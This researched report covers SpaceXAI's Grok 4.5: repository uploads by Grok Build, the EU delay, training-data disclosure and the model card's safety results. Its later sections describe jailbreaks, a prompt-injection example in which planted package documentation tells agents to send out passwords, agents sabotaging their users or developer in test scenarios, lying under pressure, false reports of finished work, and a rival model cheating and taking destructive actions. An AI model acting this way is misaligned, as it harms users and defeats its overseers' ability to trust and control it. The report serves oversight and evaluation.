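OpenAI's Sam Altman had meanwhile called the uploads "concerning", a word Musk often uses about other people's conduct. The code for OpenAI's Codex was already public. Musk replied a few hours later, promising to make Grok Build's code public too, and SpaceXAI released it on Wednesday, 15 July.

SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) presents the release as a way to build a reliable harness and let programmers extend it. The announcement doesn't mention the uploads. Willison presumed the company was trying to win back users' trust.

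The license, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use and change the code. Willison counted 844,530 lines, somewhat fewer than in Codex. He found remnants of the code for uploading to Google Cloud, but the function for uploading a session now only returned an error. The Stochastic Parrot searched the released code in October and found no mention of Git bundles or of the setting that had disabled the uploads.

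The release was rushed. Elliot Arledge, an engineer who tried to run its tests, had to fix more than 190 errors before they would start. After that, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. SpaceXAI kept working on the public version, and its GitHub page shows an update on 10 September.

Programmers can now read the harness and build their own copy. If they connect it to a model on their own computer, none of their code needs to leave the machine. Someone who installs SpaceXAI's ready-made program still has to trust that the company built it from the published code. SpaceXAI released everything in a single commit, without the project's earlier history, which might have shown who added the uploads and why.

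### Deletion, explanation and consequences

No outside party appears to have confirmed the deletion. SpaceX's statement was inconsistent: it first referred to "all retained data deleted" and then said "we are deleting" the data. On 14 July, cereblab said the deletion had not yet been confirmed complete, and TNW reported that no independent audit had verified it. An audit would have to cover backups and any copies made by staff. Musk said that week that outside reviewers would be able to check the software running X against its published code. Slashdot's account of the Grok Build release includes no similar offer for the deleted repositories, though SpaceX invited researchers to report security flaws for rewards of up to $20,000.

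Deletion also can't undo an earlier leak, so Axios told developers they might have to replace their passwords and keys. It remained unclear how many users the uploads had affected, how long SpaceXAI had stored their code and whether anyone had looked at it.

SpaceXAI has not explained why it collected whole repositories by default. Musk's remark about debugging is the closest thing to an official explanation, and it is partly plausible. Copies of a project before and after each turn would help an engineer work out what an agent did wrong, but debugging would not normally require years of Git history. The copies could also be useful for training. Gergely suspects that a few engineers simply wanted to make debugging easier.

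No regulator or court is known to have taken action over the uploads. The OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* classifies them as an AI incident, but the entry is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. In August, SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs. MLex reports that the disputes include privacy, sexualized deepfakes and intellectual property, but does not name Grok Build.

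The effect on business customers is equally hard to trace. Gergely considered the stored passwords reason enough for a company to ban Grok Build, but did not name one that had. TNW reports that a quarter of European firms had banned Grok, but only as background on Grok's older privacy problems. GitHub added Grok 4.5 to Copilot less than two weeks after SpaceXAI released the code, so the incident evidently did not deter every large company from adopting the model. But Copilot users did not have to trust Grok Build, because Copilot has its own harness.

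## Where the model could be used, and the delay in the European Union

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 first to programmers and office workers, and two weeks later to users of the Grok chatbot. On 8 July, SpaceXAI offered the model in Grok Build, through its API and in add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Cursor offered it in its desktop, web and iOS apps, its command-line tool and its SDK, a kit for building Cursor's agents into other software.

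Falcon Internet (2026) also lists five gateways, which let customers use many companies' models through one account. SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't mention them, so the model's availability there is less certain than on the other channels.

| Date in 2026 | Where Grok 4.5 became available |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Grok Build, all Cursor plans, the API and the Office add-ins; reportedly also OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks |
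| 17 July | The API console for users in the EU |
| 22 July | grok.com, X, and the Grok apps for iOS and Android |
| 28 July | GitHub Copilot |

SpaceXAI's *Bringing Grok 4.5 to iOS, Android, Web, and X* (2026) suggests that ordinary users could ask the model about big purchases or travel plans. By then the company also had an Outlook add-in. GitHub offered the model on five Copilot plans, in editors including Visual Studio Code, JetBrains and Xcode. It was off by default on the two plans for companies, where an administrator had to turn it on.

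Users in the Cursor forum thread *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!* complained that Cursor capped the model's context window at 256,000 tokens, about half of what the API and Copilot allowed. Cursor also didn't accept customers' own API keys for Grok 4.5, so programmers who already paid SpaceXAI for API access couldn't use their accounts there.

### Blocked in the European Union

None of SpaceXAI's products offered Grok 4.5 in the EU on launch day. The company expected to open access in mid-July and gave no reason for the delay. Cursor promised access "in the coming weeks".

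In Cursor, the model was missing from the list, and some users reported this as a bug. The block seems to have depended on where a person was, since a Californian traveling in the region couldn't see the model either. One EU user got around it with a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Another customer was annoyed to be paying for Cursor's Ultra plan but shut out during the week when usage of the model was discounted.

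Some journalists blamed the delay on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In *Grok 4.5 in Cursor Cuts Token Costs, EU Blocked*, Chizhik (2026) attributed the delay to the Act's obligations for "particularly capable models", but cited no source and acknowledged that SpaceXAI had given no detailed reason.

Better evidence comes from Cursor's support forum. In the thread *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*, a reply on Cursor's behalf attributed the model's absence to "notification requirements under the EU AI Act". A reply in *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings* gave the same explanation. Cursor had trained the model with SpaceXAI and was selling it, so its staff probably knew the reason, although support staff may simplify legal matters.

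xAI's earlier decision to hold back Grok 3 in Europe points to a different law. MSPoweruser's *Why is xAI's new Grok 3 model not available in Europe?* quotes a notice in which xAI cited data protection and privacy rules. Those rules could have played a part again, but nobody at Cursor or SpaceXAI is known to have mentioned them in connection with Grok 4.5.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 53(1)(d) also requires them to publish a summary of the training data. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting a model on the market.

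The EU applies further rules to the most powerful models because it considers them a possible "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. Of the rules described here, only these include a notification. Under Article 52, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

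Cursor's explanation therefore makes sense only if Grok 4.5 passed the threshold. SpaceXAI has not published how much computation it used to train the model, and pretraining alone might not have been enough to pass it. The earlier estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ operations for 10 trillion tokens is below the threshold, although xAI used more tokens than that.

Cursor's figures for Composer 2.5 suggest a much higher total. That model's base, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Cursor attributed 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to its own training. If Kimi K2.5's training was the other 15%, the total was about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Cursor said in May that its larger model with SpaceXAI would use ten times as much. If that model was Grok 4.5, it used about 19 times the threshold. This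 estimate is rough, but Grok 4.5 would still be above the threshold if it were ten times too high.

SpaceXAI also seems to have expected to train models of this size. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only one of the three chapters of the EU's voluntary code for developers, the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

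But the duty to notify the Commission does not explain the delay, because Article 52 does not require developers to get permission. A reply from Cursor that the model was "in the process of being accepted in the EU" was therefore misleading. The notification should also have come much earlier. According to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers plan their computing in advance and can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Musk announced on 25 May that the base model had finished training. If SpaceXAI knew by then that the model would qualify, its deadline was 8 June at the latest, a month before the launch.

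The AI Act is the most likely reason for the EU delay, but the evidence doesn't show which requirement SpaceXAI had yet to meet. The company may have notified the Commission late or needed more time for other documents. It published the model card on 14 July, the date it had given for the EU release, which fits the second explanation. One forum user asked why other AI companies had not delayed their models in the EU. Those companies are subject to the same law, so SpaceXAI could probably have avoided the delay.

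### When EU users got access

In its training-data summary, xAI gives 14 July as the date it placed Grok 4.5 on the EU market. xAI last updated the summary on 8 July, so the date was a plan and doesn't prove that anyone in the EU could use the model that day.

The first confirmed date of EU access is 17 July, nine days after the launch, when the model became available to EU users in the API console, according to SpaceXAI's *Release Notes*. Some users may have missed the news because the model's overview page carried a "not available yet" note until 21 July, according to *xAI Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the company's documentation.

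Cursor's date is less clear. The company changed its forum announcement to "now available everywhere" but did not date the edit. A reply to someone using a version of Cursor built on 12 July still treated the missing model as normal for EU customers, so access came later than that. Cursor may have opened access on 14 July, which would make xAI's date correct even though access through the console came three days later. Cursor had extended its double-usage offer through 21 July, so EU customers who got access by the 17th could still use the offer for a few days.

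### What xAI disclosed about the training data

The training-data summary is a form with tick boxes and short text fields. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) requires developers to fill it in before they put a model on the EU market. SpaceXAI filed it under its legal name, xAI LLC, and listed a representative in Tallinn, Estonia.

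xAI ticked the highest size band for all four types of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, a million hours of audio and a million hours of video. It collected the data up to June 2026. The model card gives January as the pretraining cutoff, so the newer material presumably went into the later stages of training.

The form covers six main categories of sources, and xAI reported using all of them. Its answers contain few details:

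| Category | What xAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Material "from the Internet"; no dataset named |
| Licensed data | Text and images; no licensor named |
| Private data from other third parties | Data from unnamed partners |
| Web crawling | Its own crawler, from January 2024 to June 2026; kinds of websites, but no addresses |
| User data | Conversations with Grok and data from other products |
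| Synthetic data | Material generated by its own models, including Grok |

Some of these answers leave out the requested information. One field is for the most relevant domain names the crawler visited, but xAI gave descriptions such as "community sites" and "region-specific portals". The owner of a news site or a programming forum can't tell from these descriptions whether xAI copied their site.

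The user data section is also incomplete. xAI confirms that it trained on data from its other services, but when asked on the form which ones, it mentions only conversations with Grok and links to its privacy policy. Elsewhere in the document, it promises not to train on X data from users who have opted out, which implies that it trains on data from other X users. xAI says it filters the data to reduce personal information, but gives no measure of how well the filtering works.

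xAI never mentions Cursor, although Cursor had announced on 8 July that it had contributed trillions of tokens. SpaceX did not yet own Cursor, so the natural place for this data was the section on private data from third parties. There the form asks developers to list such datasets "if publicly known". xAI wrote "Not applicable" and added only that it had worked with partners to get data from a "diverse set of domains". It could argue that the public knew about Cursor's contribution but not about any particular dataset. That is a narrow reading, and it leaves a programmer who uses Cursor with no way of learning from the form that such records were used.

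Another gap concerns copyright. EU law generally lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. Developers use the form to explain how they respect these reservations, including which opt-out methods they recognize. xAI's only example is the opt-out for X users. It doesn't say whether its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file many website owners use to tell crawlers to stay away.

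This answer matters more for xAI than for most of its rivals because xAI did not sign the code's chapters on transparency and copyright. According to the Commission, it must therefore show by other means that it meets those obligations. In a July 2025 statement in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI supported the part of the code on safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

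### How other developers filled in the form

Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compares the summaries of 11 models. Six of them, including Grok 4.5, are in the top band for text and the other five are in the middle band, which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. These are some of the answers:

| Developer and model | Text tokens | Categories of sources reported |
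|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Over 10 trillion | All six |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Over 10 trillion | All six |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Over 10 trillion | All six |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | Over 10 trillion | Public and synthetic |
| Swiss AI, Apertus-70B | Over 10 trillion | Public |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 11B | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Public, licensed, crawled and synthetic |
| Bria, Bria 3.2 | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Licensed |

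The size bands are nearly useless for comparing large models. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and Grok 4.5 has 500 times as many, but both fall in the same band. The top band has no upper limit, so Grok 4.5 could have trained on 11 trillion tokens or 40 trillion. Developers can choose to give more precise figures, as Bria did when it reported using up to 19.2 billion tokens of text and 479 million images.

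The source categories reveal more, but they don't show how much data came from each source. A developer answers "yes" whether it licensed one small archive or most of its data. xAI was not unusually evasive in this part of the form. Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, and Microsoft answered some yes-or-no questions with prose.

Maynard describes xAI as the first developer in the comparison to publish a summary without signing the code. This seems to be wrong, because xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta, whose model is in the same comparison, is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

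The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline", so it was never meant to be a full inventory. Maynard notes that it was also meant to protect trade secrets. A coalition of 38 organizations representing creators and copyright holders objects that the form gives them too little information to enforce their rights. xAI's summary supports their complaint, since it doesn't identify any websites or licensors.

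### Enforcement from 2 August

When Grok 4.5 reached the EU, the Commission could not yet punish a developer for a poor summary. The rules had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the API console opened to EU users.

Since then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order corrections. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, and 3% of that would be $96 million.

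The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it questions a developer before using its formal powers. These talks could happen without the public knowing. Maynard had found no public reaction from the Commission to xAI's summary by late July. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents rather than training data.

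## 14 to 20 July 2026: the model card and its safety measurements

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July without a model card, the document in which it normally reports its safety tests. The first card is dated 14 July, and SpaceXAI revised it on 20 July. Programmers had used the model for almost a week before they could look up how often it answered dangerous requests. Users of the Grok chatbot got the model on 22 July, when the card was already available.

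The revision corrected many capability scores but left all of Grok 4.5's own safety results unchanged. It also changed SpaceXAI's description of how it ran some of the biology tests.

### Earlier cards

xAI had done much the same a year before. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described such reports as standard in the industry. xAI did publish a card for Grok 4 eventually, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, refers back to it. In between, the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and in doing so broke a safety policy it had published that August, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

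The most thorough of these documents is xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. It covers an earlier Grok model that was already in the company's apps by then, so this card may have been late too. But nearly all of it is about safety, and it includes several tests that SpaceXAI left out of the Grok 4.5 card three months later. SpaceXAI says the primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities.

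### What California's law requires

The timing was also a legal question because California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report, which can be a model card, must include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

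This law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken this law by not publishing the required report alongside Grok 4.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. In February, the group claimed that OpenAI had failed to keep its own safety commitments, which SB 53 makes binding, when it released GPT-5.3 Codex (Fortune, 2026). These are a campaign group's arguments, and there is no known court ruling or enforcement action against SpaceXAI over the card.

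SB 53 may not cover Grok 4.5. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The rough estimate based on Composer 2.5 is about 1.9 × 10²⁶, but it could easily be off by more than a factor of two, so SpaceXAI could argue that the model falls below the threshold.

If the law does apply, a card published six days after launch looks late, unless SpaceXAI had published the same information elsewhere on 8 July. The card also lacks some items on the law's list. It doesn't give the model's release date, supported languages or a contact address, or mention whether outsiders assessed catastrophic risks. The launch announcement does give the release date.

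California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. That is a small penalty for SpaceX, which receives about the same amount every 35 minutes from renting chips to Anthropic.

### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

In most of the card's safety tests, SpaceXAI gives the model requests that it should refuse, and a second model judges whether it refused. In the general test, the requests were in six languages and the harmful intent ranged from obvious to well hidden. Grok 4.5 answered 1.1% of them.

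These are the main results, all at high reasoning effort:

| Test | Result | Who made the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1.1% answered | SpaceXAI |
| Harmful requests with jailbreaks | 0.73% answered | SpaceXAI |
| Child safety | 0.0% answered | SpaceXAI |
| Self-harm | 0.5% neither refused nor redirected to help | SpaceXAI |
| Biological weapons | 97.9% refused | SpaceXAI |
| Chemical weapons | 96.7% refused | SpaceXAI |
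| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 97.9% refused | Scale AI |
| Political bias | 20.4% | SpaceXAI |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | SpaceXAI |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.67% | Outside researchers, with SpaceXAI's grading |
| Reports of finished work | 84% true | SpaceXAI |

SpaceXAI has not published the questions for its own tests, so nobody else can repeat them. An outsider could approximate two rows, because the radiological and nuclear questions come from FORTRESS and the honesty questions come from MASK, which are both public benchmarks.

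A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, for example by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. SpaceXAI used a changing collection of jailbreaks, some in a single message and others spread over a conversation. Grok 4.5 answered fewer requests in the jailbreak test than in the general test. Jailbreaks don't make a model safer, so the two tests must have used different requests, perhaps with more obviously harmful ones in the jailbreak test.

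An average of 0.73% could also hide a serious weakness. The average would be the same if one attack in 137 worked every time and the rest never did, and anyone who found that attack could use it repeatedly. The Center for AI Safety reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found such attacks, called universal jailbreaks, for GPT-5.6's hacking abilities "within hours" during pre-launch testing. OpenAI said it had fixed them before releasing the model. SpaceXAI's card doesn't break down results by type of attack, so readers can't use it to rule out a similar problem in Grok 4.5.

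The model card also omits the number of prompts in each test, which matters most for the perfect score on child safety. If that test had 300 prompts and Grok 4.5 refused them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000 prompts, the upper limit would be about 0.1%.

The self-harm test requires more than a refusal. The model should decline to assist, stay supportive and direct the person towards help, including in longer conversations. It failed in about one case in 200, a low rate that would matter more once SpaceXAI put the model in its consumer apps.

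Grok 4.5 answered 2.1% of the dangerous biology requests and 3.3% of the dangerous chemistry requests, compared with 1.1% of harmful requests in general. The weapons questions may have been harder to recognize, but they are also the ones where a single detailed answer could do the most damage.

SpaceXAI ran the weapons tests with all of its safeguards on. It trains the model to refuse, adds standing instructions about honesty and weapons, and can add input filters that block certain topics. According to the card, Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with these filters, so some products may not have them. Without them, the model could answer more weapons requests than it did in the tests.

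### Virology and the missing threshold

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work with viruses. Dozens of expert virologists contributed its questions, many of which ask what went wrong in an experiment. Grok 4.5 answered 65.5% correctly. SpaceXAI's card gives no human score or rival's score for comparison, but xAI had included a human baseline in April, along with results for two older Grok models:

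| Test | Human baseline | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 55% | 54% | 65.5% |
| WMDP, biology | 61% | 87% | 91% | 90.9% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 43% | 83% | 90% | 87.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 76% | 79% | 87.0% |

WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone make weapons. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures. On that test, the older models chose from a list of answers, while Grok 4.5 had to name the mistake without one, so its improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

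Grok 4.5 scored three times the human baseline in virology, but that doesn't make it a better virologist than the experts. xAI warned in April that such baselines probably underestimate specialists working on questions from their own field, and a person still needs equipment, materials and manual skill to grow a virus. However, people usually learn troubleshooting through years in a laboratory, so the 11-point gain over Grok 4.20 is more worrying than a similar gain on textbook facts would be.

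SpaceXAI nevertheless concludes that the model has "solid but sub-threshold dual-use knowledge". Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that helps both legitimate researchers and people planning harm. The obvious place to look for the threshold is xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, last updated on 30 December. It names both the virology test and WMDP as benchmarks but sets no limit for either. Its only numerical limits are these:

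- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.
- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK.

The company said in the framework that it planned to add more thresholds. It may have set one for virology since then, but it hasn't published a number, so readers can't check the "sub-threshold" claim. The card doesn't name the framework.

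Both published limits apply to the model's behavior rather than its knowledge. Under this policy, a model could score 100% on the virology test and still go on sale if it refused enough dangerous questions. This is defensible because the same knowledge is useful to vaccine researchers, but it relies entirely on refusals. Grok 4.5's results of 2.1% and 3.3% are within the 5% limit, assuming the card's questions are similar to SecureBio's. SpaceXAI has not published a separate jailbreak result for biology.

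SpaceXAI also judges that the model would give only limited help to "an already-trained actor", but people without training also pose a risk. xAI warned in its framework that AI models without safeguards could lower the barrier for people trying to develop such weapons, and a model that can explain why an experiment failed would probably help a beginner more than an expert.

SpaceXAI said in the first card that it had scored WMDP with the model's safeguards in place. According to the revised card, it ran the biology tests without safeguards unless stated otherwise. The WMDP scores in the two cards are the same to a tenth of a point, so one of the descriptions must be wrong. The revised one is more plausible, because filters would probably have blocked some questions and lowered the score. If the first was right, the WMDP scores understate the model's knowledge.

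### Political bias and sycophancy

Grok 4.5's worst result in the behavior tests was on political bias. SpaceXAI asked the model about contentious issues in opposing ways and checked whether it favored one side or gave an opinion where it should have stayed neutral. The model did one or the other 20.4% of the time. SpaceXAI calls this rate "contained", but it is high for a model that Musk described as "maximally truth-seeking".

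The result doesn't show which side the model favored, or whether it favored the same side each time. A model that leans towards whatever the question implies has a different fault from one that always favors the same party. The distinction is especially important for Grok because Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts before answering some political questions. SpaceXAI published no scores for other models on this test, so Grok 4.5 could be better or worse than its rivals. The contents page of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* no longer lists the test.

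Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user disagrees. In an example from the Grok 4.20 model card, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and suggests nitrogen. The correct answer is hydrogen, but a sycophantic model would agree with the user. In SpaceXAI's tests, misleading information like this lowered Grok 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.01%.

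That figure is a net change, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the misleading hints turned 51 right answers out of 10,000 into wrong ones, but the model corrected 50 other mistakes when it answered again, the drop would still be 0.01%, although 101 answers changed. In April, xAI measured the share of answers that changed, which was 4% for Grok 4.20. Comparing the two results therefore can't show how much the model improved.

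xAI had also used a harder test in April. It took real conversations and made two versions of each, in which the user held opposite beliefs, for instance that aliens were or weren't real. Grok 4.20's response differed substantially between the versions in 35% of the pairs, about the same as Grok 4's. SpaceXAI did not report this test for Grok 4.5.

### Lying under pressure and false reports of finished work

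MASK tests whether a model will say something it doesn't believe. The tester asks the model a question in a situation that rewards lying, then asks it again neutrally and compares the answers. Suppose the model is told to protect a company's reputation, and a customer asks whether the company has ever recalled a product. If the model says no to the customer but yes when asked neutrally, it has lied.

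Grok 4 lied in 43% of these cases, Grok 4.20 in 27%, and Grok 4.5 in 0.67%. Grok 4.5's rate is not directly comparable with the others because SpaceXAI changed the grading, and no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is reasonable for an actor's lines in a play, but harder to justify for the company spokesman above, because a real customer would be misled whether or not the model was playing a role. SpaceXAI has not published what Grok 4.5 would score under the old grading, or what Grok 4.20 would score under the new one.

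Under either version, the limit of one-half in xAI's framework is very loose. Even Grok 4 would have passed.

FalseClaimBench, the test of agents' reports on which Grok 4.5 scored 84%, is closer to daily use. An agent could report that both tests for the `median` function pass when it ran only one of them. It might not be lying, since agents can lose track of what they have done. A model could therefore score well on MASK and still give false reports fairly often.

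SpaceXAI defines the score as the percentage of "fully true claims/reports", which could refer to whole reports or individual claims. If it counts whole reports, about one in six contains something false. If it counts individual claims, a report with five claims would be entirely true only about 42% of the time (0.84⁵), assuming independent errors.

By dropping GPT-5.5's score, the revision also made Grok 4.5's lead over the runner-up look bigger, at 25 points instead of 19.

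### The tests missing since April

Several of the April tests have no counterpart in the Grok 4.5 card, including those on which Grok 4.20 did worst:

| Test in the April card | Grok 4.20's result |
|---|---|
| Carrying out malicious tasks as an agent (AgentHarm) | 30% |
| Obeying instructions planted by an attacker (AgentDojo) | 33% |
| Cooperating with misuse when its system prompt encouraged it | 32% |
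| Acting against its user in sabotage scenarios | 14% |
| Acting against xAI in sabotage scenarios | 4% |
| Remarking that it might be in a test | 9% |

The first two gaps are the most serious, because SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.5 mainly as an agent. AgentHarm gives a model openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment, and the tools to carry them out. Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request in ordinary chat but complied with 30% of the AgentHarm tasks. A model's refusals in chat are therefore weak evidence that it will refuse harmful tasks as an agent. SpaceXAI states that its chat results "also apply to Grok Build", but apart from cybersecurity, it gives no separate figures for tasks with tools.

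AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to install a package whose documentation tells agents to send the project's passwords to a certain address. The agent might do so without telling the programmer. Attacks like this succeeded against Grok 4.20 a third of the time. The card doesn't show whether Grok 4.5 is any better, although xAI promised in its framework to evaluate resistance to prompt injection continually.

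The sabotage figures come from an audit that xAI built on Petri 2.0, an automated tool from Anthropic that invents detailed scenarios to put a model under pressure. In one kind of scenario, the model discovers that the people it works for are planning something terrible, such as flooding a village. Grok 4.20's 14% sabotage rate applies to such test scenarios, not to ordinary jobs. Still, an agent that decides for itself to act against its user could do real damage if it is wrong, and Grok 4.5 works for longer without supervision than its predecessors did.

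The last row of the table affects all the others, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user. xAI could count only the cases in which Grok 4.20 mentioned suspecting a test, so 9% is a minimum. The Grok 4.5 card doesn't address this problem.

SpaceXAI did measure one ability that bears on the loss of human control, but presented it as a selling point. Its internal test has 29 tasks in AI model development, such as finding reward hacking in a training run. The company says it wants to know how far Grok 4.5 can automate the training and evaluation of "new versions of itself". Many experts consider fully automating this work a severe risk, according to the Center for AI Safety, but SpaceXAI's card discusses only the benefits.

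### Outside testers and the rival companies' reports

The Grok 4.5 card names no outside organization that tested the model's safety, though Artificial Analysis, Datacurve and Mercor supplied some of the capability scores. In April, xAI said it had given outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals and look for deception, but it didn't name the evaluators or publish their findings. SpaceXAI may have arranged something similar for Grok 4.5 without mentioning it.

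OpenAI's GPT-5.6, launched the same week, shows what outside testing can add. The UK institute jailbroke the model, and the nonprofit evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026), an article from an AI-written news site, reports that OpenAI's own system card describes the model claiming work it had not done and taking destructive actions nobody had asked for. Although these findings reflect poorly on GPT-5.6's safety, they alerted its users to particular failures, and users of Grok 4.5 had no comparable warning.

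SpaceXAI had Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at hand when it revised its own model card, since it cites all three as sources for its cybersecurity comparisons. The company should not be singled out too harshly, though, because in July the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, rated every leading developer's practices inadequate and gave none higher than a C+.

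SpaceXAI designed its safeguards with a different aim from Anthropic's. It calls them "high-precision and non-intrusive" and promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". This promise seems directed at Fable 5, which falls back to Opus 4.8, though not silently. Because Fable 5's filters also caught harmless requests, a less intrusive model would have appealed to biologists and security engineers.

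SpaceXAI says it paired its dangerous prompts with benign ones to guard against blocking harmless requests, but it published the rate of mistaken refusals only for cybersecurity. Readers can't judge how precise the safeguards are in other areas without that rate, because a model that refused every question about biology would score 100% on the weapons test and still be useless in a laboratory. A biologist choosing between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 would have had to try both to compare how often they refuse harmless questions.

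## Cybersecurity abilities and safeguards

On launch day, Cursor wrote only one sentence about Grok 4.5's hacking ability, saying it had "added new safeguards reflecting the model's cybersecurity capabilities". It did not describe the safeguards or publish any test results. The companies evidently thought the model could do damage in this area, but programmers could not see how capable it was until the model card of 14 July.

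The UK government's AI Security Institute sees cyberattack ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Grok 4.5 fits that pattern. SpaceXAI and Cursor emphasized software engineering in its training and did not announce any training in hacking, but it scored close to the best models on CyberGym, the main cybersecurity test in the card.

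### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 software projects and that the projects' programmers had already repaired. For each flaw, the agent gets a written description and the code from before the repair, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw.

Suppose a video player crashes when it opens a certain kind of damaged file. The agent looks for the flaw in the code, writes a file meant to trigger it, tries the file on the unrepaired player and revises it if nothing happens. The grading software then opens the file in both the unrepaired and repaired versions. The file must crash only the unrepaired version, which shows that the agent triggered the described flaw rather than another one.

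Security engineers reproduce reported flaws to confirm that they are real. Doing so can also help attackers, because many people keep using old versions after a fix is released. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. The best model in their 2025 tests, GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, completed 22% of the tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had reached 83.1%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security company depthfirst.

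The test covers only part of a hacker's work. The flaws are all errors in how programs handle memory, mostly programs written in C and C++. The description tells the agent roughly what to look for, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find unknown flaws. In the card, SpaceXAI says the test includes "assembling working exploits", but an agent can pass by crashing a program, without taking control of anything.

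### How Opus 4.8 went from 0% to 78.1%

SpaceXAI has published three versions of its CyberGym comparison, the last of them in the card for Grok 4.6, the next model:

| Model | 14 July | 20 July | Grok 4.6 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | – | 83.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 81.8% |
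| Opus 4.7 | – | 73.1% | – |

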